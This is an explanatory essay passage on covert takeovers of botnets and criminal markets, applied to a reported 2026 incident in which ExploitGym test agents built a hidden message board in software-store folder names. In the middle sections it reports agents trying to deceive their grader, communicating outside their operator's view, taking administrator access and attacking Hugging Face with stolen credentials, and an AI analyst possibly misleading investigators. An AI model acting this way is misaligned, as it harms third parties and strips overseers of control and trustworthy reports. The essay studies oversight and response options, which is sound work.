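The researchers' server only had to send a short acknowledgement. Without it, the infected computers would have moved on to the .biz address, which the criminals owned. Unlike the Dutch police who later ran Hansa, the researchers did not have to imitate anyone's writing or settle disputes.

In ten days, 182,800 infected computers contacted the researchers' server and sent login details for 8,310 accounts at 410 banks and other financial institutions. The computers used more than 1.2 million IP addresses, because many internet providers keep changing their customers' addresses, so counting addresses would have exaggerated the botnet's size almost sevenfold. The researchers got a better count from an identifier that Torpig calculated from each computer's hard disk.

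But the researchers controlled only part of the system. A separate program, Mebroot, had installed Torpig on the computers and was controlled through its own, better protected servers. On 4 February the criminals used Mebroot to send out a new version of Torpig with a different formula, and the researchers lost control 11 days before their addresses ran out. By then the criminals had infected another 49,294 computers.

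According to *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011), the researchers could have sent the infected computers new settings, but feared unforeseen effects on, say, a hospital server. They decided against an uninstall command for much the same reason. In November 2009 about 50,000 infected computers were online at once, roughly as many as during the takeover. The researchers had given banks and police useful information, but the botnet was, in their words, "virtually unscathed".

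### Emotet and the police update

Police went further with Emotet, which infected computers through Word documents attached to emails. Its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers, and those criminals installed programs such as ransomware. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's several hundred servers and redirected the infected computers to servers run by the police, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

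Europol planned to use the seized servers to send every infected computer that still contacted them an update that would deactivate Emotet, the security company Arete reported in *Good Europol Hunting* (2021). The update cut a computer's connection to the botnet but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already let in, according to the US Justice Department, quoted in ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. An owner whose computer also had a program for stealing bank details still had to find and delete it.

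The Dutch police had hidden their takeover of Hansa from its users for a month, but in this operation the police announced their takeover in the week it happened. They used the servers mainly to repair the damage, so secrecy would have gained them little once they had control. The Dutch police also found a database of stolen email addresses and passwords and set up a website where people could check whether theirs were in it.

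Even in the takedown of the Emotet botnet, police were interested in the people behind the program. CyberScoop describes a video of Ukrainian officers raiding an apartment and confiscating equipment. Anderson reports in *Europol Announces Takedown of the Emotet Botnet* that the operation took two years to plan. Torpig and Emotet were simple enough for such long preparation to work, since the infected computers kept contacting their servers in the same way until the operators changed the program. AI agents, by contrast, can change their methods within hours.

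### The message board of July 2026

In early July 2026, the AI company OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. The test makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into this way, so many agents had an impossible task.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. One agent found it could create folders there and leave messages in the folder names, and others soon did the same. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

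These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them the contents of the board and about 1,300 agents' records, including the reasoning that agents write out before they act. According to this reasoning, the agents were mostly looking for ways to deceive the program that graded them. They attacked Hugging Face to try to find out how that program worked.

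The board is the best available test case for a covert takeover because agents used it outside their operator's control. The case is unusual, though, because OpenAI owned the server, ran nearly all the agents and could stop them. An authority facing agents on unknown computers would have none of these advantages.

### What an observer could have learned

Someone secretly reading the board could have seen requests for help, shared code and stolen credentials, and could have identified the agents assigning work. One agent, PHASEONE[big] (the investigators removed part of its name), sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The observer would have seen most of the agents' communication. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through the software store, but some agents also shared files on outside services.

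The messages were harder to understand than to read. The board's first message was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". An agent with a similar task could tell that the sender had found its flaw useless, but a police officer would probably not have understood it. Even the investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and they learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit to OpenAI, when they had fuller records. The agents also sent at least 5,855 files, of which the investigators decoded 4,489 and read far fewer.

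Volume would have been another problem. The Dutch police struggled to process 1,000 Hansa orders a day, while the board received about 14,000 messages and files a day. Wijk and his colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of their analysis, using about $400,000 in credits over six days of work at OpenAI. They took longer to study the five days of messages than the agents on the board had taken to write them.

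The AI analysis was also unreliable. It missed data, invented differences between datasets and sometimes repeated an agent's favourable account of its actions. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately. An authority secretly watching a board would need similar AI analysis and have much less time to check it.

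The observer would also not have seen the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI held separately. The board would have shown that hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face, but OpenAI's records of their reasoning were much better evidence of why. If agents ran on the computers of someone who refused to cooperate, an authority that controlled only their message board might never learn their aims.

Police who infiltrate a criminal group can often find an informant. The investigators searched all the records and found only three to six agents whose reasoning mentioned alerting a human to other agents' misconduct, and none of them did. Some reported their concerns to the message board instead. An authority secretly running the board would have received those reports, but they would have been a tiny part of the traffic.

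### What waiting would have cost

The main events, in Coordinated Universal Time, were as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to the software store, where agents are already leaving messages |
| 6 July | After an outage, OpenAI switches to a fresh copy of the store, which erases the messages |
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first agents in the investigators' records start work |
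| 8 July, by 17:00 | Agents are exchanging messages again |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose files |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own code on a Hugging Face machine |
| 12 July, early morning | Agents have reached private database records; at about 01:30 many agents stop running |
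| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

The agents went from finding credentials to running code inside Hugging Face in about 30 hours. A day's delay on Hansa meant roughly another 1,000 drug orders, most of them small. An observer of this board who spent a day trying to understand the plan after the first credentials appeared would have finished a few hours before agents could run code on another company's machines. Waiting also quickly became more harmful, because each success drew in more agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined it.

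An observer could have left the board open and warned Hugging Face on 10 July about the exposed credentials. The company would then have had most of a day to cancel them before agents began reading its files. The warning might not have stopped the attack, since the agent could have looked for other credentials, but it would have required very little of the observer.

This resembles the way the FBI quietly gave Hive's decryption keys to victims. Judging from the records, agents might not have realised what was happening. When Hugging Face cut them off, one agent attributed the loss of access to an expired token. Another put an error message down to maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait. These are only a few examples from the end of the attack, when the most active agents had already stopped.

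### Nobody to arrest, but someone to imitate

Unlike Hansa, the agents' message board had no administrator to arrest, because it existed only as folder names in a software store. An authority could have gained control of the machine with OpenAI's cooperation or, presumably, through a court order. It would not have had to learn an administrator's habits, as the police did with Hansa.

An authority that took over the software store might not have kept control of it. By 13 July, agents had obtained administrator credentials for the store, as if Hansa's vendors had gained administrator access to the server the police were running. The Torpig researchers lost their botnet because someone else could still change the program. An authority would face a similar risk from agents that can break into the service they are using.

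Officers could also have posed as one of the coordinating agents. Agents often followed instructions from others they knew only by a name on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from PHASEONE[big], directly or through others. When other agents asked, some ran experiments that were likely to end their own run. One accepted such a request, announced the test and never posted again.

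An impostor might therefore have persuaded some agents to stop. In one case, an agent asked whether it should email a dataset's owner for access, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. The police could not have banned drug sales on Hansa without exposing themselves, but vetoes from other participants were normal on the board, so officers could have used one to prevent harm.

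Vetoes did not always work, though. Agents sometimes ignored each other's instructions to hold off, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Officers could not reliably answer that quickly, even working in shifts, so an authority would need software to write at least some of its messages. It would then be running its own agent among the others, and that agent might also misunderstand the situation.

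On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, much as Hansa's vendors used PGP. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day. An authority that seized the server would not get those keys. Signing therefore made imitation harder, but it was still possible because at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

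### Protections, rivals and fear

Hansa's users relied on the site to protect their messages, photographs and payments. The message board offered no such protections, so an authority could have read what agents posted without sabotaging anything. Techniques like the altered encryption box would matter more on a service that promised agents privacy or safe payment, but no published case involves agents using such a service.

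Agents may also be more likely than Hansa's vendors to notice that a service has changed. When a shared file disappeared, a member of the team that used it investigated, waited for the responsible agent and then put up a replacement. Other agents noticed that their machines sometimes reset, and one built an automatic log of the resets. But agents often explained the changes wrongly. One predicted a wave of resets from a handful of examples, and other agents soon showed it was wrong. If an authority staged a fault, as the Dutch police did to delete Hansa's photographs, agents might investigate it more closely than the vendors had and still not suspect the police.

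The arrival of AlphaBay's users on Hansa has no close equivalent among AI agents. Those users moved because they remembered AlphaBay, read recommendations and wanted somewhere safe to trade. The agents that OpenAI started on 7 July were new runs, and they rebuilt a message system within about 20 hours because they had similar abilities, similar impossible tasks and access to the same kind of software store. They soon had two boards, and the second became far more popular within hours.

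OpenAI's switch on 6 July was therefore like an ordinary takedown, except that the agents recovered faster than any drug market has. To stop the agents from communicating, OpenAI would have had to remove their ability to leave messages for each other or stop running the agents. An authority that secretly controlled one board could not be sure that agents would move there after another closed.

Fear is the effect of the Hansa operation least likely to carry over to AI agents. A vendor who learns that police ran Hansa may worry about prison and distrust the next market. The computers infected by Torpig could not react this way, although Torpig's operators later adopted stronger encryption, possibly because of the takeover. AI agents fall somewhere in between. They can read and act on news of a takeover while running, but a new run normally starts without the previous run's memories. The news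 would affect the new run only if it came across a report, received one from another agent or had learned about the takeover in training.

Agents can still distrust what they read. After the impersonation on 13 July, one agent noted in its reasoning that messages could be "maliciously" faked because anyone could post under any name. This distrust could slow a group of agents down, even though none of them fears punishment. It could also make agents ignore a useful warning from the authority or another agent.

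### The people in the data

Police identified Hansa's vendors in order to arrest them, which can close a vendor's business. An AI agent cannot be arrested, and its name on a message board may last only as long as its run. Stopping an agent also may not end its work, because a copy can continue from its notes. The agent that started the July board, for example, passed a file of notes to PHASEONE[big], which had the same task and more computing time left.

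The more useful identities would belong to people, such as the customer renting an agent's computer or the owner of the account used to pay for it. An authority could find different information depending on which service it controlled. The following is inferred from how such services normally work, since nobody has published an account of a takeover of this kind.

| Service | What secret control could reveal | What the authority would be supplying |
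|---|---|---|
| Rented computers | Disks, instructions, logs, the customer's payment details and possibly a copy of the model | The machines that agents run on |
| Message board | Plans, requests and shared files | A way to coordinate |
| Credential store | Which stolen accounts agents can use | Access to those accounts, unless the authority cancels it |
| Payment account | Who sends and receives money | The means to buy more services |
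| Market | Orders, sellers and payments | A place to trade |

Rented computers look like the most promising target because a host can usually copy a customer's disk. But many agents send requests to a language model that runs on the model developer's servers, so the rented machine would contain only the agent's instructions and an access key. The key could identify the account the developer is charging, and closing that account would stop the agent without a covert operation.

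Much of the data would concern victims. The July agents used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. They also broke into a customer's test environment hosted by Modal, a company that rents out computing power, and used it as a base for the attack. An investigator who traced the attack to that customer would have found another victim. Torpig's data could have misled investigators in a similar way. One infected computer supplied 30 credit card numbers, but the researchers found that its owner worked from home for a call centre, and the cards seemed to belong to the company's customers.

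An authority would therefore need to find out whether each person had deployed the agents, profited from them or only had a password stolen. The people whose passwords were stolen would need a warning, as in the Torpig and Emotet cases, but the warning might expose the operation.

### Whether agents could keep themselves running

A covert takeover makes most sense if agents can survive without their original operator. METR uses the term "rogue replication" for a scenario in which agents copy themselves onto computers outside their developer's control and obtain the money and computing power to keep running. Such agents would have to keep paying for computing power or stealing it, so they would leave traces with hosting and payment companies.

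The July agents were not close to this, because although they got into outside machines, the attack still depended on agents that OpenAI was running. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of those agents stopped at once, and the investigators could not establish why. All 11 agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day, and the attack wound down. OpenAI also said it had seen no agent succeed in creating a Hugging Face account.

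These agents were trying to pass a test, so the evidence does not show how well they would have done if they had been trying to copy themselves, though finding stolen credentials and persuading others to help would be useful for that too. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. For now, the evidence suggests that when agents run on a known company's machines, the company can stop them more easily than police could outwit them.

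### Who could lawfully do it

The company that owns a service is usually in the best position to watch it. Stone-Gross and his colleagues, who studied Torpig, cite a clause in American wiretap law that lets system administrators monitor a network to protect it and its users. A lawyer also told them that recording what reached their server might not count as wiretapping, because the infected computers had sent it there. The Dutch police could have made a similar argument about the messages they saved on Hansa, but the Torpig researchers were private, and one lawyer's opinion does not settle what police may do.

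A police takeover would need a firmer legal basis. The Dutch infiltration power used on Hansa applies to a group of people reasonably suspected of crimes. If criminals were using agents to steal from banks, the people behind the agents would probably meet that condition. If agents misbehaved without anyone intending it, there might be no group of suspects to infiltrate, and police would need the service owner's consent or another legal power. The rule against entrapment would matter less, since it protects human defendants, but it could still matter if prosecutors charged someone for what an agent did at an undercover officer's suggestion.

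Reading a board is also legally simpler than sending commands. An officer who told an agent to stop would affect a program on someone else's computer, possibly in another country. The agent might be halfway through changing a hospital's files, and stopping it then could cause the kind of accident the Torpig researchers feared. In the Emotet case, police worked with prosecutors or judicial authorities from several countries, and the update was narrow. An order covering thousands of agents with different tasks would be much harder to write.

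### When to close the service at once

The Dutch police got evidence by running Hansa in secret that they would not have got from an open seizure. An authority would have gained much less by secretly running the July board, because its messages were already readable and OpenAI had the agents' records. Wijk and his colleagues did their whole investigation afterwards, from a copy of the board that OpenAI made on 20 July.

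Copying the data so late was risky because, according to OpenAI, agents had enough access by 19 July to alter or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much, but could not be sure. An authority or company would do better to copy the data as soon as it finds the board, then stop the agents and study the copy. It should also close the gap that let the agents communicate, since otherwise the next ones may build another board within a day.

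Secret control is easier to justify when nobody knows where the agents are running and the service is the only link to them. Closing the service could leave them running elsewhere, while watching it might lead to the host or the person paying. The authority would still need a way to limit the harm, such as cancelling stolen credentials, and software that could raise an alarm quickly. It should also decide in advance what would make it close the service, because there may not be time for a meeting. On the July board, a sensible point to close it would have been the first posting of working credentials for another company.
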